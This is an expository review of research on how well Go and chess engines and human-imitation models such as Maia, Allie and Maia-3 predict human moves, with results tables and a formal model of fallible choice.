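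In ladders, playing unlike people was simply a weakness. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested their program on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. It played them better at some times than at others and never became fully reliable, even when it searched four times as many positions per move. They suspect that networks of this type memorize particular ladders because the networks' design makes the general rule hard to learn.

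### Agreement with professionals during training

Facebook's AI researchers built ELF OpenGo as an open version of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. Their work provides a better record of how a single network's agreement with people changes as it learns. Tian and colleagues trained a 20-block network, without changing its size, on 1.5 million batches of positions from self-play. During training, they compared its predictions with the moves in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. Those games came before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so the professionals weren't copying AlphaGo's moves from that match.

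The rate at which the network matched the professionals' moves levelled off at about 46% after roughly 125,000 batches, 8% of the way through training, but its playing strength kept improving. Tian and colleagues measured that strength against a prototype that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The new network drew level with the prototype after about a million batches and was winning 60% of their games by the end of training. They conclude that the later gains in strength may not have come from predicting professionals' moves better.

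After the first stage of training, AlphaGo Zero became much stronger, but its network's predictions matched human moves about as often as before. This contradicts any simple rule that greater strength makes a network better or worse at predicting people.

AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network was 2.3 points more accurate than its 20-block network. Since ELF OpenGo's agreement with professional moves levelled off in a network of fixed size, this difference may come more from the larger network's size than from its longer training. This reading is tentative because the two teams used different professional games and training schedules. For the same reason, the three-point gap between ELF OpenGo's 46% and the 49.0% of AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network doesn't show that one program played more like people than the other.

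The match rate can stay constant while the moves that match change. A network might stop playing a human opening while learning a tactical move that professionals always find, and the average would stay the same. Tian and colleagues split the games by stage and found that agreement on the first 60 moves lagged behind agreement on moves 61 to 180. Agreement eventually settled at different levels in different stages, which they attribute to early positions having more reasonable options. These averages still don't show whether the network was replacing one set of human moves with another.

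A program can also become stronger by searching more, with no change to its network. Doubling ELF OpenGo's search added about 200 Elo points, but the network's rate of matching human moves stayed the same because the network was unchanged. A curve of the network's agreement with human moves therefore leaves out the strength that search adds.

Minigo is another open reimplementation. Its developers' log of training runs, *Results*, describes one in which the network first learned from professional games and then continued with self-play. Its openings closely resembled those of professionals at first, but it later dropped some common human patterns and began to play many invasions at the 3-3 point, as programs trained only by self-play tended to do. Professionals played such invasions too, so part of the change was in how often the program chose them. The log gives no percentages for matched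 moves.

This run never became as strong as the best networks from two earlier runs that had started from random play. As with AlphaGo Master, starting from human games gave no lasting advantage. But this was only one run, and the log records large swings in strength between successive networks, so the result is weak evidence that human games did harm.

The Minigo runs also differed from one another. In one of the earliest, the program opened at the 3-3 point almost every time. A later run reached professional strength and came to prefer the 3-4 point when playing black, which led to patterns very different from those of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Self-play programs evidently don't all converge on one opening style. Some of AlphaGo Zero's differences from people may therefore have been accidents of its training, with little effect on how often it won.

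## Do stronger chess engines predict human moves worse?

In a 2020 test of chess engines on human games, the strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela chose the same move as the human player more often than their weaker versions did. As Stockfish searched deeper, its match rate first fell, then rose and levelled off. Later tests found little difference between weak and strong versions of Leela. Nobody appears to have measured how often today's best engines match human moves when they search as they would in a tournament.

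### Stockfish and Leela at different strengths

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the engines on their nine test sets, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. They varied Stockfish's strength by limiting its search depth, from 1 to 15 plies. For Leela, they chose eight versions of very different strengths. The versions' labels, such as "Leela 3200", use Leela's internal rating scale.

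The table gives the best result for five versions of each engine, with the rating band where it occurred.

| Engine | Best move-matching accuracy | Players' rating band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
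| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

In each engine's rows, the strongest version matches human moves most often, so accuracy does not simply fall as engines get stronger.

Leela's accuracy rose by almost 20 percentage points. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because Leela starts training from random play and its early versions are poor at chess. *The human side of AI for chess*, a Microsoft Research post about the same experiment, reports that the weakest version, Leela 800, matched fewer than 20% of the moves of 1900-rated players. But accuracy kept rising among the strong versions. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of moves in every rating band, and Leela 3200 did about six points better on the 1900 band.

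Stockfish's results varied much less. Its accuracy fell by almost four points between depth 1 and depth 5 but had recovered by depth 9. It rose by only half a point between depths 11 and 15, although Stockfish is considerably stronger at depth 15. That gain is probably real, because sampling error on test sets of about 500,000 positions is under a tenth of a point.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues don't explain the dip at moderate depth, but they also report how often the programs chose the same move. Stockfish agreed with Leela 3200, a very strong engine that never trained on human games, in 47% of positions at depth 1, 41% at depth 5, 46% at depth 9 and 47% at depth 15. The dip also appears in this comparison, which suggests that Stockfish's moves at depth 5 are generally odd and that the dip has little to do with people in particular.

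One possible reason is this version's hand-written scoring rules. At depth 1, it mostly plays moves that immediately improve its position under those rules, and these may often look natural. At depth 5, it plays for a position several moves away and may misjudge what happens after that. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

### Why weakening an engine doesn't make it human

Strong engines are discouraging to play against, so chess sites offer weaker versions. At the time of the 2020 test, Lichess had eight computer opponents, each a version of Stockfish with a different depth limit. A depth limit can lower an engine's results to those of an 1100-rated player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether it also makes the engine choose the moves such a player would.

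Every version of Stockfish, even at depth 1, matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players. At depth 15, it matched 1900-rated players about five percentage points more often than 1100-rated players. The deeper versions were also better than the shallower ones at predicting players of almost every rating. If searching less deeply made Stockfish play like a weaker human, the shallow versions should have been best at predicting weak players. The strongest version available is therefore the best choice for predicting a fairly weak player with Stockfish, even though it plays far better than that player.

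Leela's weaker versions matched the moves of 1100-rated players more often than those of players at any other rating. This is weak evidence that they played like beginners, because a stronger version predicted the same beginners better. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of the moves of 1100-rated players, while Leela 2200 matched 37.1%.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that Stockfish gains and loses strength "largely orthogonally" to the way people do. This means the moves that change when Stockfish searches deeper are mostly different from the moves that change when a person improves. A shallow search is thorough up to its depth limit but misses anything beyond it. A weak human player may overlook a threat one move away yet follow a familiar sequence of exchanges to its end. A shallow engine and a weak player can score equally well against the same opponents but make mistakes in different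 positions.

Engines can also be weakened by adding deliberate errors. Stockfish has 21 built-in skill levels, from 0 to 20. According to *Mixture of Masters*, the program plays inferior moves from its list of candidates more often at lower levels. The skill level does not change the search depth. The Stockfish project gives approximate ratings of 1,320 for level 0, 2,204 for level 5 and at least 3,200 for level 20.

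This method can produce almost any rating, but it tends to make the engine worse at predicting people. Suppose that in some position 40% of people play the engine's first choice and 10% play a particular inferior move. If the engine plays the inferior move 30% of the time and its first choice otherwise, its expected match rate falls from 40% to 31% (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%). A deliberate error raises the match rate only when the inferior move is more popular than the engine's first choice, and the engine has no information about which moves are popular.

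CSSLab describes depth-limited Stockfish as ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in. Many of the mistakes weak human players make are regular enough to predict, as the Maia models show, so these players aren't just strong players with noise added.

The description "largely orthogonal" fits Stockfish between depths 11 and 15, but it is too strong for Leela, whose predictions of human moves improved greatly as it got stronger. Leela's choices also moved towards those of better players. Leela 1000 chose the same move as the Maia network for 1100-rated players in 32% of positions and the same move as the one for 1900-rated players in 28%. For Leela 3200, the figures were 57% and 63%. Some agreement of this kind is expected, since strong engines and strong people both find good moves more often than weak ones do.

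### Strong engines often disagree with each other

McIlroy-Young and colleagues counted how often each pair of programs chose the same move across all their test positions. Strong engines didn't match each other much more often than the 41% or 46% rate at which engines match human moves, so those rates don't necessarily show that engines play very differently from people.

| Pair of engines | Positions with the same choice |
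|---|---|
| Stockfish depth 9 and depth 11 | 74% |
| Stockfish depth 11 and depth 15 | 69% |
| Leela 2700 and Leela 3200 | 62% |
| Stockfish depth 15 and Leela 3200 | 47% |
| Stockfish depth 5 and depth 15 | 47% |
| Stockfish depth 1 and depth 15 | 45% |
| Leela 1000 and Leela 3200 | 28% |

The strongest Stockfish and the strongest Leela chose different moves in 53% of positions. Leela 3200 matched Stockfish's moves about as often as it matched those of 1900-rated people. Even a single engine changed its move in 31% of positions when its search depth increased from 11 plies to 15.

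Many positions have several good moves, and an engine's choice among them can depend on small differences in how it scores them. There is therefore no single "engine move" in each position that people either find or miss, and, as with AlphaGo Zero, a mismatch need not mean that the person made an error. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that Leela matched people more often when the best move was much better than the second-best, which is consistent with many mismatches coming from positions with several good moves.

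Results from endgames also suggest that engines can disagree often without making many serious mistakes. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested later versions of both engines on positions with three to five pieces. These endgames are completely solved, so researchers can check whether a move throws away a win or a draw. Using only its network, without search, each engine made such a mistake in fewer than 2% of positions overall. If the engines made these mistakes as rarely in ordinary positions, nearly all of their disagreements would be between moves that lead to the same result. Ordinary positions are much harder, so the share of mistakes is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to explain disagreement in half of all positions.

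Leela 3200's moves matched those of the Maia network for 1900-rated players more often (63%) than those of Stockfish at depth 15 (47%). Commentators had described AlphaZero, on which Leela is based, as playing in a more human style than older engines, and this result seems to support them. However, Maia uses a modified version of Leela's network design, which may make the two more alike. Maia also predicts the most likely move for a whole group of players, which is easier to match than one person's choice.

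### Later tests of Leela and Stockfish

Tang and colleagues tested both engines again in 2024, on 106,740 positions from rapid games played in December 2019. They divided the players into three groups by rating.

| Players' rating | Stockfish depth 3 | Stockfish depth 9 | Stockfish depth 15 | Leela 1500 | Leela 2200 | Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 36.2% | 36.0% | 36.9% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 40.0% |
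| 1600 to 1999 | 38.3% | 38.8% | 39.8% | 44.5% | 44.0% | 44.3% |
| 2000 and above | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 47.8% |
| Average of the groups | 38.4% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 43.6% | 44.0% |

Stockfish again matched human moves more often when it searched deeper, but the gain depended on the players' ratings. Going from depth 3 to depth 15 added 3.9 points for players rated 2000 and above, and only 0.6 for players below 1600. The top group has only 8,181 positions, so each of its figures has a margin of error of about one point, but the gain is much larger than that.

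Leela's accuracy hardly changed with its strength. The weakest of the three versions had the highest average, half a percentage point above the strongest. This conflicts with the 2020 test, where Leela 2200 did not exceed 37.1% in any band. Both tests found similar results for Leela 3200, so they conflict on the weaker versions. The two teams may have used different networks under the same labels, or given them different amounts of search. Neither paper reports how much Leela searched.

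Neither set of figures shows a clear decline in Leela's agreement with human moves as it gets stronger. If the later figures are right, Leela resembles ELF OpenGo, the Go program whose agreement with professionals levelled off early in training while it kept getting stronger. If the 2020 figures are right, Leela's agreement was still rising at the strongest version tested.

Siu and Istead provide the newest figures. They tested five recent Leela networks, using each network's top-ranked move without search. On 25,000 positions from Lichess games played in 2023, all five matched 39.0% to 39.4% of human moves. On in-person tournament games, they matched 46.4% to 47.7%. Both tests included openings. The networks differ in size and design, but Siu and Istead don't rank them by playing strength, so their results can't show whether the stronger ones matched human moves more or less often.

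One of these networks, BT4, can be compared roughly with the older versions. It matched 40.8% of human moves on 127,852 positions from rapid games played in December 2019, the same kind of games that Tang and colleagues used. On average across Tang and colleagues' three groups, weighted by number of positions, Leela 3200 matched 42.3% and Leela 1500 matched 42.7%. The two sets of positions seem about equally hard, since Maia-2 matched 52.8% of moves on both, although Siu and Istead used a version of Maia-2 trained on blitz games.

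BT4's score is about 1.5 points below Leela 3200's, which might be the start of a decline at high strength. The gap might also come from a difference in search, since BT4 ran without search and the older versions may have used some. A fair test would run the old and new networks on the same positions with the same search.

The engines have become much stronger since 2020. Monroe and colleagues report that replacing Leela's older network with their transformer added more than 100 Elo points to the full engine. Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Leela, using a transformer, beat Stockfish in the final of the eleventh Top Chess Engine Championship Cup, a knockout tournament for 32 engines.

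Monroe and colleagues argue that playing well and being compatible with people need not conflict, because their network design improved both Leela's strength and Maia-3's predictions of human moves. But Leela and Maia-3 are separate networks, trained on engine games and human games respectively. The results show that a better design helps with either task. Monroe and colleagues don't report how often the stronger Leela matches human moves.

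The evidence for Stockfish is even older. The 2020 test used its hand-written scoring rules, which a small neural network has supplemented or replaced in every version since Stockfish 12, according to Sadmine and colleagues. Neither McIlroy-Young and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested Stockfish beyond depth 15. Tang and colleagues describe even a depth-20 search as playing at human grandmaster level. That probably underestimates recent versions, but engines in tournaments search much deeper than 20 plies.

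No published test appears to measure how often current Stockfish, or Leela with a full tournament search, matches human moves as its search grows, so the trend at far superhuman strength is unknown. The half-point rise in match rate between depths 11 and 15 is too small to show whether the rate would rise or fall with a much deeper search.

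## How well do models trained on human games at each rating predict people?

Networks trained on human games predict people's moves much better than engines do. In 2020 the best Maia network matched 52.9% of human moves in its best rating band, compared with 46.0% for the best engine, and newer models match about 57% on a later test set. A network trained on weak players' games predicts weak players better than other networks do, so low-rated play has patterns of its own. Maia-3, one of the most accurate models, uses the same network design as a stronger version of Leela but was trained on different games.

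### How Maia works

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia on Leela's network design, but trained it on Lichess games instead of Leela's games against itself. Each of the nine networks learned from 12 million games between players in the same rating band. Leela can go from random play to superhuman strength on that many games. The Maia networks were small, with six residual blocks, but a network with 24 wider blocks was only slightly more accurate.

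Two other choices affected accuracy more. Giving Maia the last 12 plies of the game raised its accuracy by about three percentage points, presumably because recent moves hint at a plan that the position alone doesn't reveal. Leaving out search helped even more, since adding just ten simulations per move lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

### Each network is best near its own rating

Each Maia network was most accurate on players near its training band, and its accuracy fell smoothly for players rated higher or lower. Maia 1100 did best on players in the 1200 band (50.8%), Maia 1500 on those in the 1700 band (52.2%) and Maia 1900 on its own band (52.9%). The peaks tend to lie slightly above the training band, probably because stronger players are generally a little easier to predict. The worst pairing, Maia 1900 predicting 1100-rated players, still scored 46%, as high as the best result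 of any engine on any band.

Tang and colleagues later compared three of these networks with their own model, Maia-2, on rapid games from December 2019.

| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 1999 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| 2000 and above | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

Among the three original networks, the best predictor changes with the players' rating. Stockfish and Leela show no such pattern, since strong versions of both engines predicted weak players better than weaker versions did.

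### Weak play is more than strong play with errors added

The peaks rule out a simple theory of weak play. Suppose a weak player chooses moves exactly as a strong player does, except that some fraction e of the time they pick at random among the n legal moves. The probability that the weak player makes move m is then

p_weak(m) = (1 − e) × p_strong(m) + e/n.

This formula makes the probabilities more equal but never changes their order, so weak and strong players would have the same most likely move in every position. A network trained on strong players would then match weak players at least as often as any other network could. But in the table, Maia 1100 beats Maia 1900 by three points on players below 1600, so there must be many positions in which weak players favour a move that strong players don't. Errors could also change the order if they favoured particular moves, but such errors would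 be predictable and so wouldn't be noise in this sense.

Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting the moves of low-rated and intermediate players levels off at around 50%, even for their largest networks. They suggest that these players' moves are simple enough to model but too inconsistent to predict much more accurately.

The order of moves alone also gives some information about a player's rating. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* divided Lichess players into seven skill groups and built a model of common move sequences for each. From the first 16 plies of a game, its method identified the right group up to 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

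Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied the internals of Maia-2, which takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which the move Maia-2 predicts players will choose most often is a serious mistake at the lowest rating setting and the best move at the highest.

The team asked whether the network at a low rating setting has less information about the position or uses the same information differently. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy was about 96% and varied by less than a percentage point between rating settings. The team then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into move probabilities, to choose the best move. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves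 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% even when the new layer had learned only from the network's activity at the highest setting.

The network therefore still had the information needed to find the best move at low settings, but had learned to choose a different one. However, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each type of board fact, and a layer trained for one type usually made the network worse on the others. Their 172 facts describe the current position and leave out plans several moves long. In an earlier test by Tang and colleagues, though, a broader judgement, which side stands better, became easier to read from Maia-2 as the rating setting rose. Neither experiment shows whether weak human players notice the threats they fail to answer.

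### Predicting mistakes

Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how much each human move lowered the player's chance of winning, and found that both Maia and Leela matched worse moves less often. But almost every Maia network matched more moves than every version of Leela at every level of move quality, including blunders. A strong engine can match a blunder only by making the same mistake, whereas Maia was trained on games in which many people made it.

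Maia's first choice can still miss most blunders. Suppose 15% of players blunder in some position, split evenly among three moves. A perfect model gives each move about 5%, and none of them is its first choice. This is why *Otter*, which describes a newer model of the same kind, reports that the model underpredicts blunders. It attributes this to training that gives rare events little weight. However, negative log-likelihood is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so a model can predict how often people blunder even if its first choice is nearly always sensible.

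McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player would blunder, defining a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the 18 million test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given only the board, the network was right 67.7% of the time, so much of the risk evidently comes from the position itself. Accuracy rose to 71.7% when the network also received the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's evaluation of the position.

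Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had occurred more than 10 times, a larger network predicted with 76.9% accuracy on a balanced test whether over 10% of the players had blundered. Pooling decisions averages out some of the chance in each one. Positions that recur this often come almost entirely from openings and late endgames, so the result may not hold for the middlegame.

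### From Maia-2 to Maia-3

Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one. It takes both players' ratings, sorted into 11 categories, and combines them with its analysis of the board. It uses the current position but not the preceding moves. Tang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 53.25% across the three groups in the table above, almost two percentage points more than the best single Maia network.

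Most of that margin comes from using one fixed Maia network for players of every rating. Choosing the best of the three Maia networks for each group gives an average of 52.4%, which reduces Maia-2's lead to 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also trained a version of Maia-2 on the data available for Maia, and it averaged 52.7%, 0.3 points above the best-of-three Maia average.

Maia-2's predictions improved more clearly in consistency. As players get better, they should become more likely to find the right move. In the original Maia, the probability of the right move rose steadily from one rating to the next in only about 1% of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2. Changing the player's rating in Maia-2 changed its first choice in at most 22% of positions. In the 2020 test, Maia 1100 and Maia 1300 chose different moves in 21% of positions, although their training bands were only 200 points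 apart. The tests used different positions, but the similar figures suggest that much of the disagreement among the original networks came from training them separately rather than from differences between the players.

Monroe and colleagues compared the later models on the blitz test set that Zhang and colleagues built for Allie from 2022 games. None of the models in this table uses search.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
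|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the players' rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, middle version | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Allie predicts the next move from the players' ratings and every move so far, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. It started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and was trained on 91 million blitz games. It also learned to resign, and did so in 86% of the positions in which the human player resigned and only 0.1% of the others. Adding search raised its move-prediction accuracy on this test set slightly, to 55.9%.

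Zhang and colleagues, who developed Allie, tested GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI that, as far as they knew, had no special training in chess. They gave it the game so far in standard chess notation and took its continuation as the prediction. It matched more human moves than Maia or Maia-2. Internet text includes records of human games, so a model that learns to predict text also learns something about human moves. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison is hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5 is far larger and may have been trained on many more games.

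The table may understate how well the original Maia predicts moves. Monroe and colleagues list it as using no earlier moves, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave it the last 12 plies and found that they improved accuracy by about three points. If Monroe and colleagues left these out of their test, that explains part of Maia's deficit. The older models also distinguish less among strong players, because Maia's rating bands end at 1900 and Maia-2 groups everyone above 2000 together.

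Maia-3's largest gain over Allie was in efficiency. Its smallest version came within 0.3 percentage points of Allie's accuracy with about a seventieth of the parameters. Like Leela, Maia-3 receives the current position and the seven before it. In a test with the 5-million-parameter version, accuracy was 54.0% with the current position alone and 55.4% with seven earlier positions added. Using 31 earlier positions gave no further improvement.

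The earlier positions improved predictions most for weak players, and larger networks improved them most for strong players. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to different sources of error. Weak players are inconsistent, so it helps to know how this person has been playing, but a more powerful network has little left to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to model. Maia-3 improved on earlier searchless models by up to five points for very strong players, though Carlson found that its predictions are still less accurate at elite ratings.

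### One design for Maia-3 and Leela

Maia-3 is built on a transformer design that Monroe and colleagues call Chessformer, which represents each of the 64 squares separately. In any transformer, attention controls how much the calculation for one item draws on each of the others. Chessformer adds a learned adjustment to the attention between each pair of squares, computed from the whole position. For example, it can strengthen the links between squares that are a rook's move apart.

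The same adjustment helped networks both predict human moves and play better. Monroe and colleagues compared small networks that had it with networks of similar size that marked each square's location in a simpler way. The adjustment raised accuracy on human moves from 54.7% to 55.4%, and it added 83 Elo points to networks that were trained on Leela's games and played without search.

The full Leela engine was more than 100 Elo points stronger with Leela-CF than with an older type of network of about the same size. In 2,000 games between the two versions at the fastest of three time limits, the Leela-CF version won 846, lost 223 and drew 931, a lead of 112 Elo points. At the slower limits, it led by 111 and 105 points.

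Monroe and colleagues conclude that playing well and predicting human moves need not conflict, which is well supported as a claim about architecture. Both tasks require a network to work out how the pieces relate, so a better way of representing the board should help with each. The AlphaGo Zero experiment also supports this claim. Its self-play and imitation networks shared an architecture, so the difference in how often they matched professionals' moves must have come from training.

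Maia-3 and Leela-CF share the Chessformer architecture but have different weights, because Maia-3 was trained to match people's moves and Leela-CF was trained to match the results of Leela's search. The Chessformer results therefore don't show that one trained network can both predict people's moves and play well. Where the popular move and the best move differ, training teaches the two networks to favor different moves. A better architecture could even increase their disagreement, because each network would match its own target more closely.

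The training target appears to matter a lot, since Maia-2 led BT4, the recent Leela network, by 12 points on the same rapid games.

We would need to measure how often Leela-CF matches human moves and how well Maia-3 plays to tell whether predicting human moves and playing well conflict within a single set of weights. Monroe and colleagues report neither. A more direct test would be to train one architecture on different mixtures of human and engine moves, then measure how well each resulting model predicts human moves and how well it plays.

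### Adding the clock and the individual player

A person's choice of move depends on individual habits as well as rating, but those habits are hard for a model to learn. According to Carlson, earlier researchers gained four to five points of accuracy by training Maia further on one player's games, but needed at least 5,000 games per player. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adapted Maia-2 to particular players and improved average accuracy by only 0.5%. It treats the small gain as a sign that move-matching accuracy is a poor measure of style. That is plausible, because style may show in how often a player chooses each of several reasonable moves, and a measure based only on the model's top choice can miss this.

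*Otter* added recent moves and the clock to the inputs of a model with 15.3 million parameters. Its test set contains 1.1 million positions from rapid games played in February 2025, so its results don't belong in the table of blitz results above. Given only the board and the ratings, the model matched 47.6% of players' moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the time limit and remaining time raised it to 55.2%.

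*Otter* attributes its advantage to this extra context, but the experiment probably overstates how much the context is worth. Recent moves added more than five points, well above the 1.4 points that Monroe and colleagues found. The board-only version was also weak, scoring almost six points below the published figure for Maia-2, which also receives only the board. The clearest sign of this weakness is in the first 10 plies, where the full version beat the board-only version by 12.6 points. At that stage the board largely shows which moves the players have made, so a record of those moves adds little information, and the board-only version was probably failing to use information it already had.

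Dziwniel and Lu ran a better-controlled test of whether clock information improves predictions. They trained two Chessformer networks with about 23 million parameters on the same games, but gave only one of them the time limit, the remaining time and the speed of recent moves. This information raised accuracy by 0.7 points overall and by 2.5 points when players had less than 5% of their time left.

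Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger version, with about as many parameters as Maia-3, and tested it and Maia-3 on games from May 2026. The larger version beat Maia-3 by 0.4 points under Maia-3's usual test conditions, and by 1.3 points when the test included fast games and time trouble. The two models differ in their training games as well as in their use of the clock. But when they fed their model clock data from unrelated positions, it lost most of its lead in time trouble, so much of that lead comes from using the clock.

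The smaller pair also shows that better prediction can come with weaker play. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from both networks' probabilities and used Stockfish to measure how much worse each move was than the best one. When players were nearly out of time, the network without clock data played about 15 centipawns per move better than the people it was predicting. The network with clock data came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average. In a test on positions from real games where players had less than 5% of their time left, the players blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with clock data on 11.4% and the one without on 9.5%.

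Dziwniel and Lu then gave the first network the same positions with false clock data showing plenty of time, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. In time trouble, therefore, the network that predicted people better played worse. With ample time, however, the network without clock data played worse than people did, and adding the clock made its moves both stronger and more like people's.

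## Why do the best move and the likely human move differ?

A program predicts people most accurately by naming the most popular move in each position, which is often also the best move for winning. But habit and shared mistakes can make an inferior move more popular. An engine that gets stronger therefore predicts people worse only if the moves it drops are, on average, more popular than the moves that replace them.

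### Two different targets

Let p(a) be the share of people who would play move a in a given position. Let Q(a) be the move's value, the average score a very strong player would get after making it, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Negative log-likelihood is lowest when a model's probabilities equal p, so imitation learning recovers p given enough data and a flexible enough network. A program that plays to win instead always tries to play a*, the move with the highest Q.

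In each position, the best possible predictor names the most popular move and matches a share max p(a) of people's choices. A perfect player matches p(a*). Over a set of positions, the predictor's lead is the average of

max p(a) − p(a*).

Predicting the most popular move and predicting the best move are equally accurate only if the best move is also the most popular one in every position. Nobody can directly measure how likely players are to choose the most popular move in each position, but the accuracy of any imitation model is a lower bound on the average. In the 2020 chess test, the best Maia network matched 6.9 percentage points more of 1900-rated players' moves than the strongest version of Leela did, so the best possible predictor would beat that version of Leela by at least that much.

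Now suppose a weaker engine chooses move w, and a perfect player replaces that choice with a*. Move-matching accuracy changes by the average of

p(a*) − p(w).

When a program becomes stronger, its accuracy at predicting human moves changes only in positions where it now chooses a different move. Replacing an odd mistake that few people make with a better move improves accuracy, while replacing a tempting mistake that many people make reduces it. The overall effect can be positive or negative, so a gain in strength doesn't by itself imply a loss in prediction.

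The same calculation applies to any two engines. In the 2020 test, Stockfish changed its move in 31% of positions when its search went from 11 plies to 15, and the share of human moves it matched rose by about half a percentage point. In those positions, humans therefore played the new moves only about 1.6 percentage points more often, on average, than the moves they replaced.

### A model of a fallible player

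A simple model shows how a popular move can be inferior. Each move has a habit weight t(a), the probability that the person would play it without thinking about its consequences. The person then shifts towards better moves, but only so far:

p(a) = t(a) exp(Q(a)/L) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. L measures insensitivity to value. When L is very large, the person plays from habit, and as L approaches zero, the person always finds the best move.

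The formula describes someone who wants a high value but pays a cost for departing from habit. Suppose the person chooses probabilities r(a) to maximise

Σ r(a)Q(a) − L × KL(r‖t).

Here KL(r‖t) is the KL divergence, Σ r(a) ln(r(a)/t(a)), which is zero when r equals t and positive otherwise. The formula for p implies that Q(a) = L ln(p(a)Z/t(a)). Substituting this into the expression above turns it into

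L ln Z − L × KL(r‖p).

Only the last term depends on r, and it is smallest when r equals p, so p is the best choice. Jacob and colleagues use the same trade-off to design programs, with a human policy in place of t. Tree search guided by a human policy makes a similar trade-off.

In a hypothetical position with three moves, move A is the best, with a value of 0.60, but only 20% of people would play it from habit. Move B has a value of 0.50 and looks natural, and 65% would play it from habit. Move C has a value of 0.20, and 15% would play it from habit.

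| Insensitivity L | Plays A (best) | Plays B | Plays C | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20.0% | 65.0% | 15.0% | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 32.5% | 64.2% | 3.3% | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 45.3% | 54.1% | 0.6% | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 69.4% | 30.5% | under 0.1% | 0.031 |
| 0.02 | 97.9% | 2.1% | under 0.1% | 0.002 |

A and B are equally popular when 0.20 × exp(0.60/L) equals 0.65 × exp(0.50/L), which gives L = 0.10/ln(3.25), or about 0.085. When L is higher than this, the best prediction is B, although a perfect player plays A. When L is lower, A is also the best prediction.

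In this example, the share of human moves an engine matches can also rise and then fall as the engine improves. If the people have L = 0.2, an engine that plays C matches 3.3% of them, a stronger engine that plays B matches 64.2%, and a perfect engine that plays A matches 32.5%. If the people have L = 0.05, both improvements raise the match rate.

The model's weakness is that habit is hard to observe. For any L and any set of human move probabilities, some choice of habit weights reproduces those probabilities exactly, so a good fit in one position is not evidence for the model. The model makes testable predictions only if the habit weights are set independently of the moves being predicted, or if one rule sets them across many positions.

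One such rule is to give every move the same habit weight. Jacob and colleagues point out that their method then leads to a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model in economics. A player's probability of choosing an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best action, and the value of each action reflects the other players choosing in the same imperfect way. In the example above, equal weights and L = 0.2 would give A 57.4%, B 34.8% and C 7.8%.

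If all habit weights are equal, the best move is also the most popular one at every finite value of L, so a perfect player would be the best possible predictor. With equal weights, the rule therefore can't explain why imitation models predict people better than engines do. The theory that weak play is strong play with random errors added can't explain this either.

### Regan's models of chess choice

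Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master at chess, has fitted models of this kind to tournament games. In *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, Regan and Biswas call the general approach "Converting Utilities Into Probabilities". The only information the model receives about a position is an engine's value for every legal move.

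In the version that Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, fitted, p₀ is the probability of the engine's first choice and δ is how much worse another move is. That move's probability is p₀ raised to the power

exp((δ/s)^c).

The model describes a player with two numbers, sensitivity (s) and consistency (c). A player with a smaller s notices smaller differences between moves, and a player with a larger c makes fewer big mistakes. The model measures δ in pawns but shrinks it when one side is ahead. Falling from a level position to one pawn down counts as ln 2, or 0.69, while falling from three pawns down to four counts as ln(5/4), or 0.22.

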